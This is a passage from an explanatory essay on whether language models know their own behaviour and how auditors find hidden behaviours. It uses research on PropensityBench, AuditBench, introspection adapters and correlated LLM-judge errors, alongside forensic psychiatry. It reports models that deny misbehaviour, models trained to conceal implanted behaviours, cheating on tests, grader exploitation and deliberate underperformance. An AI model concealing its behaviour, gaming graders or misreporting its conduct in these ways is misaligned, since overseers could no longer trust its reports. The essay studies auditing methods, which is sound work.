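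The clearest denials came on PropensityBench, which pressures a model to use a forbidden tool when a safe one is available. Every model predicted that it would never use the forbidden tool, but those whose behaviour varied enough to score did so at an average rate of 42%. Blandfort and Pawar excluded results with no variation to predict. This left out some correct denials, because GPT-5.5 and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 5 never used a forbidden tool in the test situations. The figures therefore show how far the remaining models understated their misbehaviour, not how often a denial is false.

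Blandfort and Pawar tested whether concealment could be the explanation, using a method from surveys on sensitive subjects. They showed the smaller models a list of behaviours that included a sensitive one and asked only how many the model would engage in, so it never had to admit to a particular one. They then compared the answers with those for a list without the sensitive behaviour to estimate how often the model would engage in it. The estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. This counts against the idea that the models had accurate answers and were withholding them, but Blandfort and Pawar accept that they cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

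They recommend asking about AI agents in general where nobody can measure the behaviour directly. (Some of Marcel's stroke patients similarly changed their answers when asked about another person's abilities.) For questions based on a description, asking about agents in general cuts the average understatement from 19 percentage points to seven, but it does not make the typical prediction closer. The average error, ignoring its direction, was 27 points for the general question and 25 for the personal one.

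On one evaluation, the general question produced much worse predictions. The models took an exam in which they could see that a wrong answer scored higher than the right one. On average, their predictions of how often they would choose the wrong answer were two percentage points too low, while their predictions for AI agents in general were 31 percentage points too high. Developers who use the general question should therefore treat the answer as a rough forecast, not as the model's self-report with its self-flattering bias removed.

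### Where other models are a poor guide

The best predictor in the study was the average of other models' behaviour, which uses no information from the subject. Its overall correlation was 0.53, but this varied widely between tests. The correlation was 0.89 on the exam with misleading points and 0.83 on the number of correct answers in each academic subject, but −0.09 on a test in which the model works as an airline's booking agent. In that test, a simulated customer keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids, and the researchers count how often the model makes a forbidden change to a booking.

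The average of the other models' results predicts the subject's well when the same situations are difficult for every model. If physics is harder than history for the other models, it is probably harder for the subject too. But in the airline test, one model may give in over refunds and another over baggage, and averaging them does little to predict where a third will give in.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the behaviour is specific to one model. Let r be the correlation between its behaviour and the average of the others, and c the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. Then

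specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, the specific share is about 0.21. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for correct answers in academic subjects to about 0.97 for the airline test.

The specific share is the most a model could add through self-knowledge, and in the airline test the models added almost nothing. The correlations for their self-reports were 0.01 when they were given a description and 0.11 when they were given the exact items. But each correlation covers only seven situations, and the "exact items" showed only the start of a long conversation. The study's evidence is therefore weakest where self-knowledge could have added the most.

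Where less of the behaviour was specific to each model, the self-predictions may have reflected a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the average of other models' behaviour, the item-based self-predictions still had a correlation of 0.12 with what the models did. This correlation could also come from something in the items that the average did not capture.

A doctor can often predict the course of an illness from how it usually goes, without meeting the patient, but the prediction will be wrong for an unusual patient. Predicting a model's behaviour from that of other models has the same weakness, and developers often investigate a model because it may be unusual. If someone has tampered with it, the behaviour of other models will not show that. The method also requires that someone has already run the same evaluation on those other models, so it cannot be used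 for a kind of behaviour that nobody has yet measured.

### Evidence for some self-knowledge

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that models' explanations of their own decisions contain information that other models' explanations lack. They gave 18 models short descriptions of real cases and asked each for a yes-or-no decision with an explanation. For example, a model might be asked whether a man in his forties with chest pain and normal blood pressure has heart disease. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a case that differed in at most two details, both with and without the first model's explanation.

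The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33%. The models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%.

Plausible medical reasoning might help the predictor whoever wrote it. Mayne's team therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had reached the same decision. The model's own explanation was better in all five families:

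| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

Rounding explains the small mismatches. All five differences are statistically significant but small. The predictors were wrong roughly 30% of the time without an explanation, so an advantage of three points means about one more correct prediction in every 100. Another model's explanation provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

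In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five of the team's predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men despite that principle.

Mayne and colleagues consider whether the advantage comes from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which other models would not have seen. This cannot fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma models had one without writing such reasoning. In a summary of the paper, the team suggest that the models may be introspecting or may have learned facts about themselves in training.

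### Whether the tasks explain the difference

In Mayne's study, a model explained one decision and the explanation was tested on a nearly identical case, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how a model's behaviour would vary across many situations. A patient may likewise know why he skipped today's tablets but have little idea how many he misses in a year.

Blandfort and Pawar have some evidence that predicting a single response and describing general behaviour are separate abilities. They trained models to predict details of their own next response, such as its second word. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its general behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest an explanation that still needs testing: the network's activations contain information about the next response as it processes the prompt,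 but no single response contains the model's rate over hundreds of prompts.

The difference in tasks is unlikely to be the only reason the results differ. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact items, they asked about each item separately and then averaged the answers, and the models still showed almost no special knowledge of themselves. Blandfort and Pawar's study also had far fewer cases to compare and could have missed an advantage as small as the one Mayne's team found, so the results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

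The outside models also differed in how much information they had about the subject. In Mayne's study, the outside model explained its own decision and had no information about the subject beyond the answer they shared, like a second doctor who reaches the same diagnosis, perhaps for different reasons. Blandfort and Pawar's outside model had the subject's record.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) suggests that this matters. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how their own answers would change in altered circumstances. They also trained each model to judge the same kind of claims about the other. The outside model did as well as the model it was judging, which therefore no longer had an advantage, even though the task was fairly close to Mayne's.

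Models sometimes describe themselves better than trained outsiders do. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to describe what happens inside a network, such as which parts of the input affect its output. The models described their own workings better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. Outsiders did better the more closely they resembled the model they were describing. But models do not have this advantage for everything. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they judge other models'.

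A fairer version of Mayne's test would give the outside model a few hundred of the subject model's earlier decisions before asking it to explain the next one. If the subject model's own explanations were still better, it would be hard to attribute that to the outside model's lack of information about the subject.

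## Auditing models trained not to admit a hidden behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar found little sign that their models were withholding accurate answers about themselves. Other researchers have deliberately trained language models to withhold such answers. They first train a model to behave badly in some way, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and then train it not to admit this. An investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is has to find it.

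This is closer to concealment than to impaired insight, because many of the models described the behaviour when asked, until further training stopped them. The models in AISI's cheating study also gave misleading accounts, but nobody had trained them to do so.

### Defendants who hide an illness

Forensic psychiatrists, who assess people for the courts, learn to look for defendants who fake an illness, but some defendants hide a real one, which psychiatrists call dissimulation. Caruso, Benedek and colleagues (2003), in *Concealment of Psychopathology in Forensic Evaluations*, found 15 such people in their own case files. Most were hiding delusions, even though the illness might have supported an insanity defence or a lighter sentence.

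Five of the 15 admitted, when the examiners confronted them, that they had hidden their symptoms on purpose. One wanted to stay in the military, and another preferred a prison term of known length to an open-ended stay in hospital. The other ten revealed some symptoms at some point but maintained throughout that they were not ill.

None of the defendants admitted anything spontaneously. Some had already been through several assessments and had prepared an account of the offence that left out their delusions. The examiners learned more by asking about other things. One examiner saw that a defendant had blocked the air vents in his cell with towels and asked him why. The defendant said someone was pumping chemical and biological weapons through the ventilation. Some patients denied hearing voices, but staff saw them talking to themselves.

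Caruso and colleagues counted concealment as deliberate only if the person admitted it, so they would have classed someone who knowingly hid symptoms and never admitted it as lacking insight. All ten people in that group had delusions, which makes lack of insight plausible, but the true split between lack of insight and deliberate concealment may not be ten to five. The team also point out that they could study only people whose concealment had been discovered.

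Patients may also hide symptoms to appear recovered. *The risk of suicide in a group of men hospitalized* is about patients on forensic wards, who may keep quiet about suicidal thoughts because disclosing them can bring constant surveillance and delay discharge.

An admission can also be false. *A Complex Case of Feigned Psychosis or Hidden Truths* (Dimitrov and McLaughlin, 2025) describes a 31-year-old man with a history of schizophrenia who said he had faked his symptoms to obtain an insanity plea. He now hoped to return to prison. Accounts from his family and the community mental health service suggested that his illness was real, but also that he was manipulative. These accounts were a good reason to doubt his admission, but they did not settle whether it was true.

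The *AAPL Practice Guideline for the Forensic Assessment* (Glancy, Ash and colleagues, 2015), written for the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, recommends that examiners compare the assessed person's account with police, medical, school and work records, and with interviews of relatives, colleagues and witnesses. Examiners should consider each informant's biases and read the records themselves, because a lawyer's summary may leave out clinically important details. Informants are generally more useful the closer they are to the person, especially if they were close at the time of the offence.

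### Fifty-six models with an implanted behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), released in February 2026, is a set of 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B on which investigators can practise. The researchers gave each version one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up almost everywhere. Others depend on the situation. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when specific legislation comes up.

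Four models share each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers also trained all 56 models not to admit their behaviour, using a more effective method for half of them. Afterwards, most models denied the behaviour or avoided mentioning it when asked.

Sheshadri and colleagues argue that the models were aware of their behaviours, because they had confessed before this last step. The evidence is stronger for the models that had learned from documents, all of which confessed frequently at first. Most of those that had learned from conversations did not confess reliably even then, and some of them may have lacked the information. However, the documents described fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour, so a confession might only repeat what the model had read about itself, as a patient might repeat a diagnosis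 from his notes.

### What the investigator found by talking

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it questioned one of the 56 models and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An LLM judge counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

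The investigator could always hold an ordinary conversation. The table shows its success rate with that alone and with some of the additional tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
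| Summaries of 50 ready-made conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the network's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Ordinary conversation was enough to identify flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. The researchers had trained the models to behave in these ways but not to talk about it. A model that always flatters people can hide this only if it stops flattering them. The patients who denied hearing voices while talking to themselves revealed their symptoms in much the same way.

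A behaviour that depends on the situation is harder to find. The investigator had no reason to claim to be an Anthropic researcher in ordinary conversation, so it rarely discovered that one model favoured them. When it had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool and a helper, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Like the question about the towels, this approach avoided the subject's prepared account.

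The helper is another language model that invents up to 100 situations at a time and collects the responses. It seems to explain most of the improvement, because the same three tools without a helper scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than conversation alone.

The best result, 58.0%, also depends heavily on how the models had learned their behaviours. For models that had learned from documents, continuing plain text succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger training. Since each of the four groups contains 14 models, the average for the models that had learned from conversations must be about 31%:

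(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 ≈ 31.4

A model trained on thousands of documents about its behaviour may produce similar text when it continues a passage. A fault that develops by accident in ordinary training need not come from such documents, so the 58.0% figure may be a poor guide to success outside the benchmark.

### What ten guesses do to the score

Suppose each guess has only a 5% chance of being right, and the guesses are independent. The chance that at least one of ten is right is

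1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

This is higher than the 35.5% the investigator actually achieved with conversation alone. The real guesses were not independent, and nobody knows the chance that each one would be right, but several of the 14 behaviours are familiar chatbot faults. An investigator could list flattery, excessive agreement and invented citations without questioning the model, and would sometimes be right.

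Every tool got ten guesses, so the rule matters less for comparing tools than for a developer who has to act on the results. If the ten guesses name different behaviours, at least nine will miss the implanted one even in a successful run. Some of those nine could still be true, because the researchers did not remove Llama's existing faults.

All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rate does not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) sets a stricter task. Its investigator sees only a model's answers to a set of questions, and must either name the single most likely hidden behaviour or conclude that there is none.

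### Why access to the network did not help more

The researchers also tried five tools that use the model's activations. Some translate the activations into a list of concepts or a description in words, while others alter them to make the model more forthcoming. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

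One difficulty was that the investigator had to know what to look for. The probes in the quantization study had labelled examples of each level of compression, but this investigator had only a long, noisy list of concepts. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The list for that model included the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for this kind of cheating.

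The questions used to collect the activations may also have been too general. Three of the five tools recorded activations while the model answered 50 standard questions about itself. One model's hidden behaviour appeared only when the user worked at Anthropic, so those activations may contain little trace of it. None of the five tools helped with that model.

Pushing the models' activations towards honesty harmed the audits most. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time following these up. An interviewer who presses a suspect too hard can also get a false confession, since pressure alone can produce one.

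These results do not show that a model's internals contain less evidence than its conversations. The best conversational tools had a helper to try many situations, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more work on the other tools could improve their results. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, descriptions of the activations raised the investigator's successes from 1 run in 16 to 14, compared with 15 using the best conversational tools.

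### Evidence the investigator did not use

A tool could provide good evidence without improving the investigator's guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. The investigator often didn't use its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text without a helper, it never did so. Misleading results also distracted it from questions that would have worked. Even with the right evidence, it could fail to think of the right explanation, which is harder than checking one that someone else has suggested.

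The ready-made conversations show all this fairly clearly. An automated tool called Petri had held them in advance, using scripts mostly about serious sabotage. With the summaries, the investigator identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as much, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which was not among the 14 behaviours.

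One model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for sycophancy.

The forensic guideline's warning about lawyers' summaries applies only in part, because the investigator could also open the full transcripts. Its caution about bias is more relevant. Glancy and colleagues generally favour reading the records before the interview, so that the examiner can ask better questions, but note that the records may bias the examiner. An investigator might do better to question the model first, write down its suspicions, and then read the file.

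### Adapters that make a model describe itself

In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tried to make the models describe their own behaviour. An introspection adapter is a LoRA, the kind of small add-on that Izawa's team trained to report compression. The researchers made hundreds of versions of Llama with known behaviours, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context. They trained a single adapter to make each version describe its own behaviour, then attached it to models they had not used to train it.

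On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses activations. The adapter's advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool. Still, the adapter got 50 of the 56 models to describe their hidden behaviour correctly at least occasionally, although all 56 had been trained not to.

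A harder test used a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader. Across 100 questions, it admitted to 16 of its 52 related behaviours with the adapter and two without it. It never mentioned their shared purpose, which was to get a high score from the grader. A wife might similarly list her husband's new habits without knowing about the delusion that explains them.

The adapter also gave some sign of deliberate underperformance in two models that AISI and others had built for an earlier exercise, in which ten methods of detection had failed. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers mentioned behaviour of this sort, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that had no such behaviour. If one model in ten underperformed deliberately, a single answer reporting it would be right only about 19% of the time:

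(0.1 × 0.33) / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

Many answers from the same model would be more informative, because the auditor could compare how often it gives such reports with how often harmless models do. Two models are too few to show how well this would work.

False reports are a general weakness of the method. A model that has none of the behaviours the adapter learned to describe still tends to report one of them, perhaps because the adapter learned to describe only those behaviours. This is especially common with the original Llama.

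Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested seven behaviours and found that introspection adapters missed some of them and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter detected all seven and produced about half as many false reports, but it requires the model's training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

The method also works less well on behaviours that were already present in the model used to train the adapter. In two tests, models described these behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% for behaviours they acquired after the researchers had trained the adapter. Relatives of people with schizophrenia can have similar difficulty identifying the person's lifelong impairments.

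### Self-report or outside measurement

The model writes the description itself, which is a reason to call it a self-report. Even an adapter that only adds the same set of numbers at one layer of a smaller model more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already in the network and that only a small change was needed for the model to report it. They do not claim that the models introspect in the strict sense of having access to facts about themselves that their training data would not reveal.

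But the researchers chose the examples, supplied the correct answers and added the weights that changed the model's answers. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines the adapter's task as answering questions about how the difference in weights between the altered model and the original changes behaviour. That difference exists whether or not the model's answers would mention it, and an adapter that describes it works rather like a measuring instrument.

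It is safer for an auditor to treat the adapter's output as an outside measurement phrased in the first person. The model's own account is still the denial it gives without the adapter. The sentence "I flatter users" deserves no extra trust for sounding like a confession, and its value depends on how often the adapter has been right about models with known behaviours. Unlike the LoRA that reported compression, which failed on new compression methods, this adapter often succeeded with models that had acquired their behaviours in unfamiliar ways. It may therefore have learned something more general, but its false reports are still too common for anyone to rely on a single answer.

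*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) tests for a suspected behaviour without using the model's own description. The method briefly trains the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, while allowing only a small share of the weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more readily, much as someone who spoke a language in childhood may relearn it faster than a beginner.

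Kane and colleagues tested this on seven smaller AuditBench models, chosen because they showed their behaviours clearly. All seven learned related behaviours more readily than the unmodified model did. The auditor has to suspect roughly what the behaviour is, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. They have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Meeting the model as a stranger

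The AuditBench investigator begins each run without any information about how the model has behaved before, and its basic tools do not let it question the original Llama for comparison. A daughter who notices that her father has become suspicious of the neighbours remembers what he used to be like and has seen him close the curtains in the evenings.

Length of contact matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model shows a behaviour in one ordinary conversation in 200. An investigator who holds 50 conversations has about a 22% chance of seeing it even once:

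1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

The records of 10,000 conversations with users would contain about 50 examples of the behaviour. One odd answer among thousands is easy to overlook, but an investigator who noticed one could search the records for others like it.

A stranger can partly make up for this by creating situations instead of waiting for them. The helper could invent 100 at once, including some that a real user might not produce in months. This works only if somebody thinks of the right kind of situation, or if the model can be led to produce it, as happened with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. No tool in the original benchmark improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

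A stranger also has no history with the subject to protect, while a relative or a developer may. The examiners in Caruso and colleagues' study were strangers too, but they could read old records, speak to witnesses and look at the defendant's cell. An AI investigator could get similar help if the developer gave it the original model, the training records and a large random sample of past conversations. It would then need to question the audited model before reading the records and conversations, or it might spend its time testing the developer's suspicions.

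## Combining informants who disagree or make the same mistakes

An auditor who has questioned a model, read its records and heard from its users may find that these sources conflict. Child psychiatrists often have this problem because a parent, a teacher and the child may all describe the child differently. Even when informants agree, they may all have made the same mistake.

### Parents, teachers and children

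In 1987 Achenbach and colleagues reviewed 119 studies in which different people rated the same child's emotional and behavioural problems. *The validity, reliability and normative scores of the parent, teacher and self* gives average correlations of 0.27 between parents and teachers, 0.25 between parents and children, and 0.20 between teachers and children. In 2015 De Los Reyes and colleagues reviewed 341 later studies. *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* (De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average correlation across all kinds of informant was 0.28 in both reviews. At a correlation of 0.28, one person's rating accounts for about 8% of the variation in another's.

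The 2015 review found that informants agreed slightly more on problems that are easy to observe, such as aggression (0.30), than on inner ones, such as anxiety (0.25). *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* reports that informants from the same setting, such as a mother and father, agreed more than a parent and a teacher did.

Agreement varies widely around these averages. *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence* (Giannakopoulos and Prassou, 2026) combined seven studies that compared caregivers' and adolescents' ratings of inattention. The average correlation was 0.33, but the range expected in a new study was −0.07 to 0.64, so in some clinics the two accounts may be unrelated.

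Adults agree somewhat better with the people who know them. ASEBA's *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology* reports average correlations of 0.43 for inner problems, 0.44 for outward behaviour and 0.68 for substance use.

### Error or a real difference

De Los Reyes and colleagues set out two competing explanations for why informants disagree about a child's behaviour. According to the depression-distortion hypothesis, a parent in a low mood notices, remembers and reports more of the child's bad behaviour, so the disagreement comes from the parent's error. Researchers have the same worry about strained caregivers of people with dementia. According to situational specificity, children behave differently in different places. A boy whose classmates tease him may fight at school and be calm at home, and then his mother and his teacher are both right.

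Deciding between these explanations requires evidence from a source other than the two informants. In one study that De Los Reyes and colleagues describe, parents and teachers rated preschool children's disruptive behaviour, and researchers observed the children independently. When only the parent or only the teacher had reported a problem, the child's observed behaviour also varied with the setting.

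De Los Reyes and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours real differences, though they accept that bias causes some of the disagreement. Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest, such as a study of adolescents in acute psychiatric care whose parents reported serious anxiety or low mood that the adolescents did not report. These patients were more likely to receive antipsychotics and to spend time in locked seclusion. The disagreement may have revealed something about the patients, but the staff may also have believed the parents and treated the patients accordingly.

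An LLM judge that reads test transcripts could similarly rate a model as careful while users complain that it is careless. The judge may be too lenient, or the model may be careful in short tests but not in long working sessions. An investigator can often find out which by giving the users' tasks to the same snapshot of the model and having the same judge rate the results. A psychiatrist cannot run the equivalent check, which would be to have a child's teacher rate the child's behaviour at home.

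### Choosing informants with different weaknesses

Kraemer, Measelle and colleagues (2003) argue in *A New Approach to Integrating Data From Multiple Informants in Psychiatric Assessment* that choosing the right informants matters more than having many. They classify informants by context, meaning where the informant sees the child, and by perspective, such as the child's own or an observer's. They aim to choose a set in which one informant's strengths offset another's weaknesses.

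A mother, a teacher and the child make a suitable set of informants. The mother and the teacher observe the child in different places, and the child can report their own experience in both. A mother, a father, a teacher and a clinician make a worse set, even though it is larger, because all four observe the child from outside.

Suppose a girl's true severity is 10 points, averaged over home and school. She is 2 points worse at home and 2 points better at school. Adults rate her 3 points too high, and she rates herself 3 points too low:

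mother = 10 + 2 + 3 = 15

teacher = 10 − 2 + 3 = 11

girl = 10 − 3 = 7

The plain average is 11. Giving the girl's rating half the weight and each adult's a quarter produces the right answer:

15/4 + 11/4 + 7/2 = 10

If her father replaced her as an informant and also gave a rating of 15, an investigator could still balance home against school, but the result would be 13 because it would still include the 3 points that all the adults add.

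The example is simpler than real life because the adults' error and the girl's are equal and opposite. With real ratings, Kraemer and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the weights from the pattern of ratings across many children. They treat what all the informants' ratings have in common as the best estimate of the child's condition, so any other influence the informants share will distort that estimate. For example, if a school has told a family that their son is hyperactive, his parents, his teacher and the boy himself may all rate him as hyperactive because of what the school said.

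*Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* (2022) used Kraemer's method without teachers, combining reports from adolescents and parents with those of observers who did not know the adolescents. For an AI system, the contexts might be formal tests and everyday use, and the perspectives might be the model's own and an observer's. Three LLM judges that read the same test transcripts would share the same context and perspective.

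### When both informants miss the same case

*Psychological Symptoms in Children with Radioulnar Synostosis*, a study of children with fused forearm bones, found that parents' and children's ratings correlated at 0.80. The researchers warn that this agreement does not show that either rating is accurate, because family circumstances such as a parent's distress could have influenced both.

Some arithmetic shows how much a shared influence matters. Suppose each of two informants misses 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will miss

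0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of c, both will miss

0.04 + (0.2 × 0.8)c = 0.04 + 0.16c

At c = 0.5, both informants miss 12% of cases, three times as many as at c = 0. When one informant misses a case, the other also misses it 60% of the time instead of 20%. At c = 1, both miss the same 20% of cases, so the second informant adds nothing.

False alarms can be a bigger problem when the fault is rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 tasks (2%) contain a fault that the model did not report. Each of two informants catches 80% of the faults and wrongly reports a fault in 10% of the 9,800 sound tasks. An investigator could act when either informant reports a fault, or only when both do.

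| Rule | Faults caught | False alarms | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One informant | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Either of two, independent errors | 192 | 1,862 | 9% |
| Both of two, independent errors | 128 | 98 | 57% |
| Both of two, error correlation 0.5 | 144 | 539 | 21% |

Raters who use the higher of two PANSS scores, one from the patient and one from a relative, follow something like the "either" rule. This rule suits a first screening, where missing a fault is worse than making an unnecessary check. The "both" rule suits a decision that is hard to reverse, but it misses 72 of the 200 faults if the informants' errors are independent.

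Correlated errors remove most of the "both" rule's advantage. Compared with informants whose errors are independent, these two agree on a few more real faults but on more than five times as many false alarms. An investigator who wrongly assumed independence would expect 57% of the joint reports to be right, but only 21% were.

### Estimating error rates without the right answers

These calculations require the informants' error rates, which normally can't be measured without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate the rates without the right answers. They developed it for patient records, where different observers may record different answers to the same question.

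1. Guess the right answer for each patient, for example by majority vote.

2. Treat the guesses as correct, and work out how often each observer makes each kind of mistake.

3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for each patient, so that reliable observers count for more.

4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

A simpler calculation shows why agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Suppose judges A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their errors are independent and equally common for both answers. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong:

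0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Similarly, A and C agree 66% of the time, and B and C 62%. Define a judge's skill as twice their accuracy minus 1, which makes A's skill 0.8, B's 0.6 and C's 0.4. For any two judges, twice their agreement minus 1 equals the product of their skills. The three products are 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. An investigator who knows only how often the judges agree can then work out A's skill:

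√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

This corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, which is correct.

The calculation fails badly if the judges copy one another. Suppose B and C are identical copies of a model that is right 70% of the time. They always agree with each other, and each agrees with A 66% of the time. The same formula then gives B and C a skill of 1, or perfect accuracy, and gives A an accuracy of only 66%, although A is actually the most accurate of the three.

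Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness, because it assumes that observers make mistakes independently of one another, given the true answer. This is plausible for clinicians who examine a patient separately. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that language models are different because they share training data, designs and often a prompt.

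### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted. Some of the agreement on wrong answers may come from tempting options that could mislead a law student just as easily.

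Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. They had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. To express how much independent evidence a panel provides, Kohli used a standard formula from survey research. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, then

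effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges like these cannot raise the effective number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Dawid and Skene's method was 70.7% accurate, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, though it did slightly better than the vote on another set of questions.

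Kohli found that item difficulty, judged by how much people disagreed about each item, explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. The difficult items include ambiguous sentences, which all nine models might reasonably read in a way that most people reject.

Panels of people were about twice as independent, with ten answers equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. Kohli estimated this by drawing answers at random from everyone who had rated an item, which would hide any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. People's true advantage in independence may therefore be smaller.

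In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) included newer models among the judges, which had to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the earlier formula, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would then both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues measured a similar increase, with shared errors at 7.7 times the independent rate.

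Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, because errors correlated at only 0.07 between the two groups. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

More independent panels were not always more accurate. On one set of questions, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. On a set about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The effective number measures how strong a panel's agreement is as evidence, but a panel of independent, careless judges can still be wrong more often than one good judge.

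### Judges that favour their own answers

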